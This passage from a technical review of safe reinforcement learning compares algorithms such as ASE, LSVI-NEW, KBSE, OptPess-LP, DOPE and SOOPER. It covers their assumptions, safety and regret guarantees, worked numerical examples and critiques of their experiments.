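The other safe versions were R-Max and ε-greedy restricted to ASE's certified set, and a variant of ASE that enlarged the set in every direction. They were as safe as ASE but took many more poor steps before settling on a good policy. The safety results are therefore evidence for the method of certifying actions, and the difference in poor steps is evidence for letting the goal policy guide exploration.

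The experiments don't show what happens when an analogy is wrong. The experimenters wrote both the environments and the analogies, so the analogies hold exactly in both environments. The learning curves also come from only five trials per algorithm. Roderick and colleagues used what they call realistic settings for m and δ_T, and a run with the theorem's m would have taken far longer.

### Is an analogy just smoothness under another name?

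One could object, with some justification, that ASE has only moved the smoothness assumption into the analogy function. A Lipschitz rule for outcome distributions is a special case of such a function, in which Δ equals L times the distance between two state-action pairs. The grid-world analogies also use a distance rule, under which the same action has the same effect anywhere within five cells.

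But analogies can be drawn without any measure of distance between states. In the platform game, two patches of concrete at opposite ends of the map are analogous, while a cell of ice and the cell of concrete next to it are not. A smooth model has trouble at this boundary, as it does when the car drives from dry road onto ice. ASE handles the boundary easily if the agent can tell from the state which surface it is on.

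The safety argument also needs less than smoothness. Since no probability lies between 0 and τ, two actions have the same possible outcomes when Δ is small enough, and the agent uses only this fact to check that a set is closed. Designers who supply an analogy for safety therefore only have to vouch that the actions have the same possible outcomes, whereas with a Lipschitz constant they would have to vouch for a rate of change.

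This can be just as hard to know. If there is wind between the tall buildings and none near the ground, the real rope has an outcome that the practice rope lacks. Suppose a gust throws the walker off balance on 10% of his steps. The true distance between the two distributions is then 0.2, and an agent that uses Δ = 0 certifies a step that it should reject. As with a Lipschitz constant that is too small, the agent can't detect the error from its data beforehand, because the practice rope has no gusts.

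ASE assumes prior knowledge of analogies instead of smoothness, which suits some problems better. Someone who has built two identical machines, one of them behind a safety screen, may be able to vouch for the analogy between them but have no idea what RKHS norm to assume. On unfamiliar terrain, smoothness may be the easier assumption to justify.

### Transitions that are linear in known features

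Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, use a different linking rule. Their agent acts in K episodes of H steps each, which all begin in the same state. It doesn't know the transition probabilities or the safety scores, and here a high score means danger. The designers describe each transition by a list of d features, φ(s, a, s′). Both unknown quantities are weighted sums of these features at each step h:

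P_h(s′ | s, a) = ⟨μ_h, φ(s, a, s′)⟩,

c_h(s, a, s′) = ⟨γ_h, φ(s, a, s′)⟩.

The angle brackets mean multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The agent knows the features and must learn the weights μ_h and γ_h.

A linear rule lets the agent generalize far beyond the transitions it has tried. Suppose that transitions with features (1, 0) and (1, 1) have scores of 0.2 and 0.3. The weights must then be 0.2 and 0.1, so untried transitions with features (1, 2) and (1, 3) have scores of 0.4 and 0.5. If the limit is 0.45, the agent may make the transition with features (1, 2) but not the one with features (1, 3). Real measurements are noisy, so the algorithm, LSVI-NEW, adds a margin for uncertainty to each predicted score.

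LSVI-NEW handles delayed danger by working backwards from the last step of an episode. It allows an action at step h only if, for every possible next state, the pessimistic score is within the limit and the state is already classed as safe for step h + 1. The method doesn't need a way back, because each episode starts afresh, but this means it has no equivalent of ASE's return paths for environments that can't be reset.

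Like ASE, the agent needs a safe start, which here is a policy whose possible transitions are all safe and have known scores. It also needs an advance list of the next states each action can lead to, though not their probabilities. Shi and colleagues argue that no safe algorithm can do well without this list. The agent may avoid the best action forever if its list includes an unsafe state that can't occur, and it may enter an unsafe state that the list omits. ASE avoids this problem because it can learn the list using τ and the analogies.

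The safety theorem says that with probability at least 1 − p, every step of every episode is within the limit. A second theorem concerns regret, the total reward that the agent loses compared with the best safe policy. Apart from logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order

d H³ √(dK) / Δ_c,

where Δ_c is roughly the margin by which the initial policy stays under the safety limit. Four times as many episodes only double this bound, so the average loss per episode shrinks. The theorem requires further conditions, including a form of smoothness for rewards and transitions. Shi and colleagues also prove that any safe algorithm in this setting can have a regret of at least H/(24 Δ_c²), given enough episodes. Halving the initial margin quadruples that amount, so an agent whose known policy is only barely safe has to pay for its caution.

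### Later work

Later papers on step-by-step safety have mostly kept the linear model and changed other assumptions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2023) drops the assumption of a safe start and allows cost functions from an RKHS as well as linear ones. Its algorithm explores aggressively. An agent with no known safe action cannot guarantee that even its first step is safe, by the argument about the Mild and Deadly environments, so such a method can limit how badly the agent breaks the constraints but cannot give the whole-run guarantee of ASE or LSVI-NEW.

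*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) keeps the guarantee of no violations with high probability, but assumes a simpler kind of danger. Only actions can be unsafe, and in every state the agent knows a safe action. It can take that action however it reached the state, so there is no delayed danger and the transitions matter only for reward.

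Roknilamouki and colleagues remove the need for star convexity, an assumption in earlier proofs that a straight line of available actions connects every available action to the known safe one. A car at a junction breaks this assumption if it can safely wait or accelerate hard to merge, but anything in between risks a collision. The new algorithm first tries random actions very close to the known safe one until its estimate of the safe set is stable, and only then pursues reward. Roknilamouki and colleagues also found and repaired an error affecting the bound on lost reward in a 2021 proof by Amani and colleagues for the star-convex case.

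Safe Stochastic Explorer (Shinde et al., 2026) almost reverses the setup of ASE, since its agent knows the transitions and learns what is dangerous.

| | Known beforehand | Learned | Linking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASE | Immediate dangers, minimum probability | Possible outcomes and their probabilities | Analogies |
| LSVI-NEW | Possible outcomes, rewards | Probabilities, safety scores | Linear features |
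| Safe Stochastic Explorer | Possible outcomes and their probabilities | Safety scores | Smoothness |

Of these three, only ASE uses samples to learn which outcomes are possible, and this works only because the number of states is finite. Roderick and colleagues name continuous spaces as a direction for future work. In a continuous space, an outcome is often a point on a continuous scale, and each point has probability 0, so no minimum probability τ exists.

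## Learning the whole distribution of outcomes in continuous systems

In a continuous space, an agent almost never sees the same outcome twice, so it can't list the possible outcomes as ASE does. It can instead learn a probability density, a function whose integral over any region gives the chance of landing there. Methods that model the next state as f(s, a) + w avoid most of this work, but only if their designers can specify the noise w in advance.

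Suppose a drone flies past the corner of a building. The same command moves it forward one metre on average, both behind the building and beyond the corner. Behind the building, it ends up within five centimetres of the average position, but beyond the corner, gusts can push it half a metre off course. A model that predicts only the average next state makes the same prediction in both places. To know whether the drone might hit a lamp post, the agent has to learn how widely the outcomes spread.

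The agent again relies on smoothness to generalize to commands it hasn't tried. Here, smoothness means that similar commands must have similar distributions of outcomes, although two runs of the same command can end in quite different places.

### Jagged paths with a smooth density

Brownian motion, the jittery movement of a pollen grain in water, shows how a very irregular process can have a smooth distribution. In its simplest mathematical form, a particle on a line moves during any time t by a Gaussian amount with variance t. Over a hundredth of a second, a typical move is 0.1, which is an average speed of 10. Over a ten-thousandth of a second, a typical move is 0.01, which is an average speed of 100. The speed keeps growing as the interval shrinks, so the path has no slope anywhere. But if the particle starts at 0, the density of its position at time t is

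p(t, x) = exp(−x²/2t) / √(2πt),

a smooth bell curve that gradually widens.

Suppose the agent can also push the particle along at a constant speed θ, and everything beyond 2 is unsafe. After one second, the particle is in the safe part with probability 97.7% if θ is 0, 97.1% if θ is 0.1, and 93.3% if θ is 0.5. The boundary at 2 is abrupt, but because of the noise, the probability of being safe changes gradually with θ. So an agent that has measured this probability at θ = 0 has also learned something about it at θ = 0.1.

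Weak noise blurs the edge much less. If the standard deviation after one second is 0.01 instead of 1, the probability falls from 99.9% at θ = 1.97 to 0.1% at θ = 2.03. Without noise, it jumps from 100% to 0%.

### Safe controls and resets

Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, base a method on this kind of smoothness. Their system follows a stochastic differential equation,

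dX(t) = b(X(t), u) dt + a(X(t), u) dW(t),

where X is the state, u the control input and W Brownian motion. The drift b gives the average direction of movement, and the diffusion a sets the size of the noise. Over a short time Δ, the state changes by about b·Δ plus a Gaussian amount with standard deviation a·√Δ. The agent knows neither b nor a. In the simulation that tests the method, a is 5 at the noisiest point and about 0.01 at the centre of the starting area, so a single limit for the whole map would overstate the noise at the start by a factor of about 500.

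The agent doesn't choose one action at a time. It chooses a control u_θ, a complete steering rule for one run, which m numbers θ describe. The agent knows the safe region but not how likely each control is to keep the system there. Its safety level is

s(θ, t) = P(the state at time t is in the safe region, under u_θ),

and the agent may run a control until time T only if s(θ, t) ≥ 1 − ε at every moment t up to T.

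As usual, the agent needs a safe start, and one known safe control is enough. It can even start from time 0, when every control is safe because the agent has not yet done anything. Since the density is also smooth in time, the agent can in principle begin with very short runs and lengthen them step by step.

The method also assumes that the system can be reset after each run, because the agent has to run the same control many times from the same starting distribution to estimate a density. The designers define a region from which a reset is possible, and each run must end there with probability at least 1 − ξ. The agent must also know at least one control that meets this condition. Brogat-Motte and colleagues note that operators can often reset a batch chemical reactor only early on, before irreversible reactions occur, while drones and driving robots can usually return to the start, at least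 during training.

This is much weaker than the guaranteed return of ASE or Safe Stochastic Explorer. If ξ is 0.1 and every run misses the reset region with that probability, the chance that 200 runs in a row end inside it is less than one in a billion. The method has no plan for the runs that miss, so in practice someone has to fetch the robot. Bonalli (2025), in a talk also titled *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, warned that resetting "might be hard" and linked it to local stochastic controllability, roughly the ability to steer a noisy system to nearby states.

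### Three models and a sampling rule

In each round, the agent runs one control Q times and records the state at a chosen time t. It places a small bump on each of the Q recorded states and averages the bumps to estimate the density of the state at time t. Integrating this estimate over the safe region estimates the safety level, and integrating it over the reset region estimates the probability that a reset is possible.

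The agent then fits three models to the results of all rounds so far: one for the density, one for the safety level and one for the reset probability. Each predicts values for untried controls and times. After N rounds, the safety model ŝ(θ, t) has the same formula as a Gaussian process prediction, with the estimated safety levels as data and a smoothing constant in place of the noise variance, and σ(θ, t) is the matching uncertainty. A control is allowed until time T if

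ŝ(θ, t) − β_s · σ(θ, t) ≥ 1 − ε for every t up to T,

and if the corresponding lower bound on the reset probability at time T is at least 1 − ξ. The number β_s is the RKHS norm of s plus an allowance for errors in the density estimates, so the designers again have to supply a bound on a norm.

Among all allowed combinations of θ, t and T, the agent picks the one with the largest uncertainty σ(θ, t). The observation time t can be earlier than the end time T, so the agent can study the middle of a run, where a reset may be impossible, as long as the run is likely to end in the reset region. The agent stops when the largest uncertainty is below a chosen threshold η.

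The theorem's version of this test is very cautious. If the kernel equals 1 at distance zero and the safety level reaches 1, the norm must be at least 1. The allowance for density errors adds up to 1 more, so this example uses β_s = 2. If the agent keeps observing its one known control at the same moment and every run is safe, it needs 419 rounds of Q runs before the lower bound at that point reaches 0.9, and no untried control can pass the test sooner.

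### What the theorem promises

The theorem assumes that the density belongs to a Sobolev space of order ν as a function of control, time and state. Roughly, its derivatives up to order ν exist and their squares have finite integrals. The order ν must be more than half the larger of n and m + 1, where n is the number of state dimensions. If Q is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

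- every control the agent runs meets the safety and reset thresholds;
- exploration stops after at most a constant times η^(−2/(1−α)) rounds, for any α above (m + 1)/(m + 1 + 2ν);
- for every allowed combination, the errors of the three models are at most a constant times η.

With two control parameters and ν = 7, the exponent in the second item is about −2.43, so halving η multiplies the limit on rounds by about 5.4.

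Engineers are more likely to know something about the forces on a drone than about the density of its position. Brogat-Motte and colleagues expect smooth drift and diffusion to produce smooth densities under standard conditions, but leave a formal analysis to future work. The theorem also has no counterpart to SafeMDP's guarantee of complete exploration, since it doesn't establish how large the set of certified controls becomes. In his talk, Bonalli announced a new result that the set of practically usable safe controls grows towards the true set at a known rate.

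### Risk at each moment and risk over the whole path

The safety level limits the risk at each moment, but the risk over a whole run can be far higher. Suppose a run has ten equal stretches, and every path leaves the safe region for exactly one of them, chosen at random. At any moment, 90% of the paths are safe, so the control meets the requirement for ε = 0.1 even though every path is unsafe at some point.

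The gap is often smaller. In the Brownian example with θ = 0, the particle has a 2.3% probability of being beyond the edge after one second and a 4.6% probability of having been there at some time during that second. But a controller that keeps pulling a robot back towards the centre widens the gap on long runs, because a robot that leaves the safe region soon returns and counts as safe again.

If a crash stopped the robot for good, the probability of ever crashing would equal the probability of being in a crashed state at the end. But the robot would then often stop exactly on the edge of the safe region. The distribution would put positive probability on that edge, which has no volume, so it would not have the smooth density that the theorem assumes.

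The risk also adds up over runs. The theorem's δ covers only errors in the density estimates. Even if every estimate is accurate, 1,000 rounds of 200 runs with ε = 0.1 allow an average of 20,000 runs to be outside the safe region at any given moment. The guarantee is therefore like a per-step guarantee, but it applies to each moment instead of each step.

Other work on stochastic differential equations deals with the whole path. *Neural Spline Operators for Risk Quantification in Stochastic Systems* (2025) estimates the probability that a system stays safe throughout a given period. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a neural network to certify that, with at least a chosen probability, a controller reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state. It assumes the equation is given, with Lipschitz drift and diffusion, so it doesn't show how to learn them safely.

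### 250,000 paths in theory, 200 in practice

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem needs

Q ≥ N^((2ν + n)/(2ν − n))

paths per control. The simulated robot has a position and a velocity in two dimensions each, so n is 4. The agent chooses two directions of acceleration, so m is 2. Brogat-Motte and colleagues use ν ≥ n + m + 1 as their example of a sufficiently smooth system, which here means at least 7. With ν = 7, the exponent is 18/10, and 1,000 rounds need about 250,000 paths per control. The experiment used 200. Even for an infinitely smooth density the exponent is 1, which would still mean about 1,000 paths.

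These figures are for a density over both position and velocity, because the density in the theory describes the full state. The density in the experiment seems to cover position alone. Brogat-Motte and colleagues plot the predicted density on a "spatial grid of 2500 points" and give a two-dimensional starting distribution, though they never state that they left velocity out. With n = 2 and the same ν, the requirement falls to about 10,000 paths.

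The proof gives no useful bound for the experiment if the density includes velocity. It bounds the error in the safety level by the largest error in the density times the volume of the safe region. The experiment's safe region is a square of 20 by 20 units with no limit on velocity, so its volume is 400 for position alone but infinite in all four dimensions. However, ignoring velocity causes a problem for resets, because a robot that crosses the reset region at high speed counts as resettable.

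To estimate safety alone, the agent doesn't need the density. It can count how many of the Q paths are in the safe region at time t, an option included in the paper's appendix. The proof requires these estimates to be accurate to within 1/√N, or about 0.03 after 1,000 rounds. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 5,600 paths per control are enough to estimate all 1,000 safety levels and all 1,000 reset probabilities that accurately with 95% confidence, however many dimensions the state has. This is far below 250,000 but still 28 times the number used in the experiment.

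### Why stricter safety gave worse predictions

In the experiment, the robot accelerates in two directions in turn for six seconds, and then a feedback controller steers it home. The noise is strongest around the point (5, 5). Each run must end within 2.5 units of the origin. The experimenters clipped the controls to keep the robot in the safe region, which makes the task easier than the theory assumes. They tried several thresholds, ran 1,000 rounds for each, and compared the predictions with reference values for 1,000 randomly chosen controls. The table gives the mean squared errors.

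| Thresholds ε and ξ | Error in safety level | Error in reset probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.701 | 0.692 |
| 0.3 | 0.522 | 0.520 |
| 0.5 | 0.374 | 0.370 |
| No constraint | 0.0023 | 0.0024 |

An error of 0.70 is very large for a probability, since a model that always predicted 0.5 would never have an error above 0.25. Brogat-Motte and colleagues' explanation is that looser constraints let the agent cover more of the control space. The formula for ŝ shows why poor coverage leads to such large errors. Far from any control the agent has tried, the kernel values are close to zero, and so is the prediction. If most of the random controls are quite safe, the model's predictions for them are off by nearly 1.

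These errors are cautious, because the agent avoids controls with a predicted safety level of 0. They don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees accuracy only for certified controls. But an average over all controls doesn't show how accurate the strict model is on the certified ones, where the agent relies on it. The evidence for that accuracy is a visual comparison for three certified controls, in which the predicted densities roughly match ten true paths each. The unconstrained error of 0.0023 is about as low as this test can measure, because each reference value came from 100 simulated paths and can itself have a variance of up to 0.0025.

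### Barrier functions and conditional mean embeddings

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also deal with unknown random dynamics, but their agent chooses an action at every step and never estimates a density. Their method, KBSE, trains a policy together with a non-negative barrier function B, like the one that Laurenti and Lahijanian used for runs of limited length. B again starts no higher than η, but it is at least ν instead of 1 in unsafe states, and c limits its expected rise per step. The bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps becomes

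(η + cT)/ν.

This bound covers the whole episode, unlike the safety level of Brogat-Motte and colleagues.

The difficulty is that the expected value of B after the next step depends on the unknown distribution of next states. A conditional mean embedding represents this distribution by the average of the kernel over all possible next states s⁺:

μ(s, a) = E[ k(·, s⁺) ].

If B is a sum of copies of the kernel, the agent can compute the expected value of B from μ(s, a) alone. It estimates this value from data as a weighted sum of B over the next states it has already seen. The weights depend mostly on how similar the earlier states and actions were to the current ones.

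Suppose three earlier transitions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and B was 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at the states they led to. The estimated average of B at the next state is 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.29. If B is 0.25 in the current state, its estimated average rise is 0.04. If B never rises by more than 0.04 on average from any state, and η is 0.1 and ν is 1, then the chance of reaching an unsafe state within ten steps is at most 0.1 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.5.

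The linking rule is that μ, as a function of the state and action, belongs to an RKHS, so similar states and actions lead to similar distributions of next states. The noise can have an unknown shape that varies from state to state. Majumdar and colleagues also require that the distributions not have heavy tails or concentrate pathologically.

KBSE fits B to states labelled safe or unsafe and refits it as the data grow. To account for errors in the estimated embedding, it adds ε·B̄ to the estimated rise, where B̄ is a bound on the norm of B and

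ε = √(C/N) · (1 + √(2 ln(1/ζ))).

Here N is the number of samples, C is 1 for the kernel in the experiments, and ζ is the accepted probability that the error exceeds ε. With ζ = 10⁻⁵, the margin is ε = 5.8/√N. The experiments used 4.2/√N, apparently because of a base-10 logarithm. By the paper's theorem, this smaller margin gives 99.3% confidence instead of 99.999%.

### What the bound is worth with few data

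Early in training, KBSE's bound on the probability of an unsafe state is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The pendulum task has 200 steps per episode, and KBSE uses 500 samples to build its barrier, so ε is about 0.26. With this kernel, no value of B can exceed B's norm, so B̄ is at least ν. If the estimated B neither rises nor falls on average, the error margin alone makes c at least 0.26ν, and the bound is at least 52.

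Adding samples tightens the bound slowly, because ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and the bound multiplies it by T. To bring the margin's contribution down to 0.1 over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be 0.0001, which requires over three billion samples, while the experiments used at most 2,000 for the barrier. A barrier that falls on average can offset some of the margin, but B can't keep falling in states where it is already near zero.

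Majumdar and colleagues nevertheless report safety probabilities between 0.572 and 0.972 for their final policies. The highest is for the inverted pendulum, with 1,000 steps per episode and 2,000 samples. It corresponds to a bound of 0.028 on the probability of becoming unsafe, which requires B to be at most 0.028ν at the start and c to be tiny. Even with the smaller margin from the experiments, the estimated average of B after the first step would then have to be at least 0.09ν lower than at the start. That would make the average negative, which is impossible because B is never negative.

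The discrepancy probably comes from the formula for c. The printed formula takes the minimum over states, but the theorem's inequality must hold in every state, which requires the maximum. The reported probabilities are therefore not reliable guarantees.

### Intervention after the fact

KBSE changes an action only once the agent is already in an unsafe state, although according to its abstract it restricts exploration to actions that bound the probability of reaching such states. In an unsafe state, the algorithm fits a linear model of the local dynamics to the last 500 transitions and looks for the action closest to the policy's choice that should bring B back to ν or below. This can help if the agent can still recover, for example when a robot has leaned too far, but it can't prevent irreversible failures such as driving off a cliff.

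The test environments tolerate such violations. All seven are simulated control tasks with an added safety limit, such as a minimum height for a walking robot's body. The cost in the last column is the average per test episode.

| Task | Violations in training | Per 100 training steps | Reported safety probability | Cost in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4,211 | 8.4 | 0.643 | 7.8 |
| Mountain car | 342 | 0.7 | 0.572 | 18.2 |
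| Inverted pendulum | 24 | 0.01 | 0.972 | 0 |
| Hopper | 5,250 | 0.9 | 0.958 | 0 |
| Walker | 7,289 | 1.2 | 0.915 | 0 |
| Ant | 105,113 | 17.5 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Humanoid | 923 | 0.09 | 0.872 | 0 |

KBSE's finished policies had no cost on five of the seven harder tasks and earned the most reward on four of those five. On the fifth, the inverted pendulum, all methods earned the maximum reward. On the four-legged Ant, KBSE earned 5,820, compared with 1,404 for the best of four alternatives, all of which limit expected cost. On the mountain car, it had the highest cost of all the methods. The average costs and episode lengths are all multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each were averaged over five test episodes, so the zero costs may come from very few runs.

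The evidence for safe exploration is much weaker. Majumdar and colleagues don't report how many violations the alternatives had during training, so the results can't show that KBSE explored more safely. Violations became rarer in some tasks. In the Humanoid task, 90% of them came in the first 21% of training. In the pendulum and mountain car tasks, 90% came in about the first 82% of training, compared with the first 90% if violations had been evenly spread.

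### Jumps

Brownian motion is jagged but continuous, whereas a jump process skips from one place to another at random times. Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave jump disturbances to future work and mention encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, as well as hybrid systems, which switch abruptly between different kinds of behaviour.

A system with jumps can still have a smooth density. If a particle in Brownian motion also gets random shoves of one metre, its density at any later time is a sum of bell curves, one for each possible number of shoves, which is smooth. But a robot that stands still until the first shove has a positive probability of being exactly where it started, so its position has no density. The proof by Brogat-Motte and colleagues relies on independent runs and a smooth density, and doesn't seem to use the continuity of the paths. Applying it to a given system with jumps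 would still require a reason to believe that the system's density is smooth enough.

Rare jumps would be a problem even with such a proof. If a pedestrian steps into the road in one run out of a thousand, there is an 82% chance that 200 runs will include no such event. The event also lowers the safety level by at most 0.001, so with ε = 0.1 the agent could still be allowed to run the control even if its model included the event.

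## Safe policies and mentors in place of smoothness

Designers who can't assume that untried actions resemble tried ones may still know a safe way to act. A factory, for example, may have a slow controller that has run the plant for years, or a person who can do the job by hand.

The argument about the Mild and Deadly environments shows that an agent that knows nothing else can't depart from this policy if the guarantee must cover the whole run. But if the guarantee only limits expected cost, and each episode starts afresh, the agent can take small risks.

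### Spending a spare budget

A robot delivers one parcel per episode. The road is safe but slow and gives a reward of 0.4. A shortcut across ice gives a reward of 1 if the robot arrives, but the robot may crash, which incurs a cost of 1 and ends the episode. The limit on expected cost is 0.05 per episode, and the agent is given no information about the probability of a crash.

If the agent takes the shortcut with probability 5%, its expected cost is at most 0.05 even if the ice is always fatal. After 1,000 episodes it will have crossed the ice about 50 times. Suppose 5 of 50 trips ended in a crash. By Hoeffding's inequality, the agent can be 95% confident that the crash rate is at most 0.27, without comparing the ice with anything else. It may now take the shortcut in 0.05/0.27, or about 18%, of episodes.

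If the true crash rate is 10%, the agent goes onto the ice in half of all episodes, for an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. One episode in twenty then ends in a crash for as long as the robot works, and each of those episodes satisfies the constraint. The chance of 100 episodes without a crash is about 0.6%. Learning does not make crashes less frequent, because the best permitted policy uses the whole budget. That policy earns 0.65 per episode on average, and an agent that crashed less often would be considered suboptimal.

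A limit of this kind suits costs that matter only on average. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) gives as examples the average power a wireless system radiates and how often a self-driving car brakes, which affects passenger comfort.

### OptPess-LP

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) turns this kind of gambling into an algorithm for any finite MDP. The agent acts in K episodes of H steps each, without knowing the transition probabilities, the rewards or the costs. The rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1. The designers set a limit τ on the expected total cost of an episode. They also give the agent a policy π⁰ whose expected cost c⁰ is below τ, and tell it the value of c⁰. The difference τ − c⁰ is the spare budget.

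The agent estimates everything from simple counts. If it has tried action a in state s N times at a given step of the episode, its margin of error is

β = √( Z / max(N, 1) ), where Z = ln(16|S|²|A|HK/δ),

and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated cost, reward and transition probability is within its margin throughout the run.

The agent then makes every cost look worse and every reward look better than its estimates ĉ and r̂:

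pessimistic cost = ĉ + (1 + H|S|)·β,

optimistic reward = r̂ + (1 + H|S|)(1 + 4H/(τ − c⁰))·β.

In the cost formula, the 1 covers the error in the cost itself. The H|S| covers errors in the transitions: the probability of each of the |S| next states may exceed its estimate by β, and reaching the wrong one can add at most H to the episode's cost. The reward bonus is larger because it must offset this pessimism. Untried actions have high estimated costs, and without a strong incentive the agent would have no reason to use its cost budget on them.

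To choose a policy, the agent solves a linear programme. Its unknowns are the numbers q_h(s, a), the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step h. The agent maximizes

Σ q_h(s, a) · (optimistic reward)

subject to

Σ q_h(s, a) · (pessimistic cost) ≤ τ,

Σ_a q_{h+1}(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} q_h(s, a) · P̂_h(s′ | s, a),

where P̂ is the estimated transition function. The last line says that the probability of arriving in a state equals the probability of acting from it. The q values must also be non-negative and match the known starting distribution. Dividing q_h(s, a) by its sum over all actions in s gives the probability with which the policy takes action a there. The result is often a random policy, like the delivery robot's even split between road and ice, which earns more than either route could within the limit.

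Early on, every policy might fail the pessimistic test, even π⁰. The agent therefore follows π⁰ until the pessimistic cost of π⁰ drops below (τ + c⁰)/2. From then on, policies that differ slightly from π⁰ also pass, and the agent can try new actions with a small probability.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every episode has an expected cost within τ. Apart from logarithms and a term that does not grow with the number of episodes, the total reward lost compared with the best permitted policy is at most of order

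H³ √(|S|³ |A| K) / (τ − c⁰).

As with LSVI-NEW, the bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes. The method uses no kernel, distance or analogy, but the agent has to learn about each state and action separately, so the bound also grows with the number of states and the number of actions.

The wait before the first gamble can be extremely long. Suppose a problem has 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode, a spare budget of 1, δ = 0.05 and a billion episodes. Even if π⁰ visits the same states every time and the cost estimates are exactly right, the margins along its path take about 139 million episodes to fall below half the spare budget. A smaller budget lengthens the wait. If the delivery robot's owner lowered the limit from 0.05 to 0.001 to get fewer crashes, the bound on the wait would grow by a factor of 2,500.

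Liu and colleagues also treat the case in which the agent knows that some policy has expected cost c⁰ but not which one. A second algorithm keeps the total excess cost below a number that does not depend on K. But this bound allows the highest possible cost in every early episode, and there are on the order of H⁴|S|³|A|/(τ − c⁰)² of these, or 20 million in the example before constants and logarithms. Because the bound covers only the total, cautious episodes can also cancel out dangerous ones.

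### A second dose of optimism

Liu and colleagues published no experiments with OptPess-LP. When Bura and colleagues implemented it, they found that it stayed with the baseline policy for long stretches. Their own algorithm, DOPE, keeps the pessimistic costs and the reward bonus but replaces the estimated transition function with the most favourable one consistent with its data. This optimism could make a dangerous policy look safe, but the pessimistic costs include a margin for errors in the transitions, and Bura and colleagues prove that this margin is enough. DOPE's bound on lost reward is smaller than that of OptPess-LP by a factor of √|S|, about 3 for 10 states.

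DOPE was compared with OptPess-LP and OptCMDP on small problems, with results averaged over 20 runs. In one problem, a base station sends video packets to a device that can buffer up to 20 of them. A fast service delivers a packet with probability 0.9 per step and a slow one with probability 0.1, and the agent may use the fast service for an average of at most five steps in each ten-step episode. The baseline policies used only a fifth of what the limit allowed. DOPE and OptPess-LP kept to the limit throughout, while OptCMDP, which has no pessimism, learned fastest but exceeded the limit by a wide margin. DOPE moved beyond its baseline policy during the experiment, but OptPess-LP did not explore enough to do so. Less cautious baselines helped DOPE only slightly, so a designer does not need a particularly good one.

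These tests check expected cost, which Bura and colleagues could calculate from the true transition probabilities. The tests don't count bad episodes. The video problem also has no dangerous action, since its cost is just the use of the fast service.

### A fallback policy for continuous systems

Counting visits doesn't work for continuous systems such as cars and drones. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) extends the idea of a safe baseline to such systems. Its algorithm, SOOPER, models the dynamics as an unknown smooth function plus Gaussian noise, as ActSafe does, and limits the expected discounted cost of each episode to d. The baseline, called a policy prior, can come from an imperfect simulator or recorded data.

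At every step, the agent's learned policy proposes an action. The agent adds the cost of the episode so far to a pessimistic forecast Q of the cost still to come if it takes this action and then follows the prior. It takes the action only if

(cost so far) + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d,

and otherwise does what the prior would do. For example, leave out the discount γ and let d be 10. The episode has cost 4 so far, and the forecast for the proposed action is 5, so the agent goes ahead. If that step costs 1 and the forecast for the next proposal is 6, the sum is 11 and the prior takes over. The last action to pass the test came with a forecast that the prior could finish the episode within budget. This is why the expected cost stays within d.

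To compute the forecast, the agent runs the prior in its learned model and adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. The theorem requires a very large penalty, about 5,900 times the model's uncertainty when γ = 0.99, costs are at most 1, there are four state variables, the noise is 0.1 and the error limits are two standard deviations. An uncertainty of 0.001 at a single early step would then add almost 6 to the forecast, while the discounted cost of a whole run can be at most 100.

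The agent trains its own policy in simulated runs of the learned model. A run ends as soon as the prior would have to take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there, so it learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely earn more on its own. A bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain leads it to gather data that will loosen the test later. Unlike ActSafe, SOOPER has no separate exploration phase and pursues the reward from the start.

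This lets Wendl and colleagues bound the total reward lost over N episodes by a constant times Γ^(7/2) · √N, where Γ is roughly the most information that the data could provide about the dynamics. The bound on the average loss per episode goes to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N. This condition is restrictive because rougher dynamics make Γ grow faster.

SOOPER uses a safe prior policy, but its proof still assumes smoothness, with a known bound on the RKHS norm of the dynamics and known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the reward, the cost and the model's uncertainty. The prior replaces ActSafe's starting set of safe policies. From every state, the prior's future cost must be no higher than that of the best permitted policy. This is a strong requirement, because a prior that drives carefully around a track but cannot recover from a skid could fail it in exactly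 the states where the agent needs the prior.

Wendl and colleagues tested a version of SOOPER that uses an ensemble of neural networks in place of the proven error limits. They trained priors under altered dynamics on five simulated tasks, then let SOOPER continue under the true dynamics. It stayed within the cost limit throughout on all five tasks and performed at least as well as every competitor that also did so. All the competitors started from the same priors. SOOPER also stayed within the limit in two further simulations, one in which the agent balanced a pole using only camera images and one in which the prior came from 2 million recorded transitions.

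The most interesting test used a remote-controlled race car, which the agent steered 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The prior came from a physics simulator, and all further learning took place on the real car. Over five repetitions, the car ended up earning about twice the prior's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout learning. This is good evidence that a crude simulator can provide a usable prior, but weaker evidence about rare disasters. In simulation, Wendl and colleagues generally estimated the expected cost from batches of 128 runs, and the average could still be within the limit if six of those runs, about one in twenty, went badly.

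They list two open problems: guaranteeing with high probability that the agent avoids particular states, and learning in a single run without resets.

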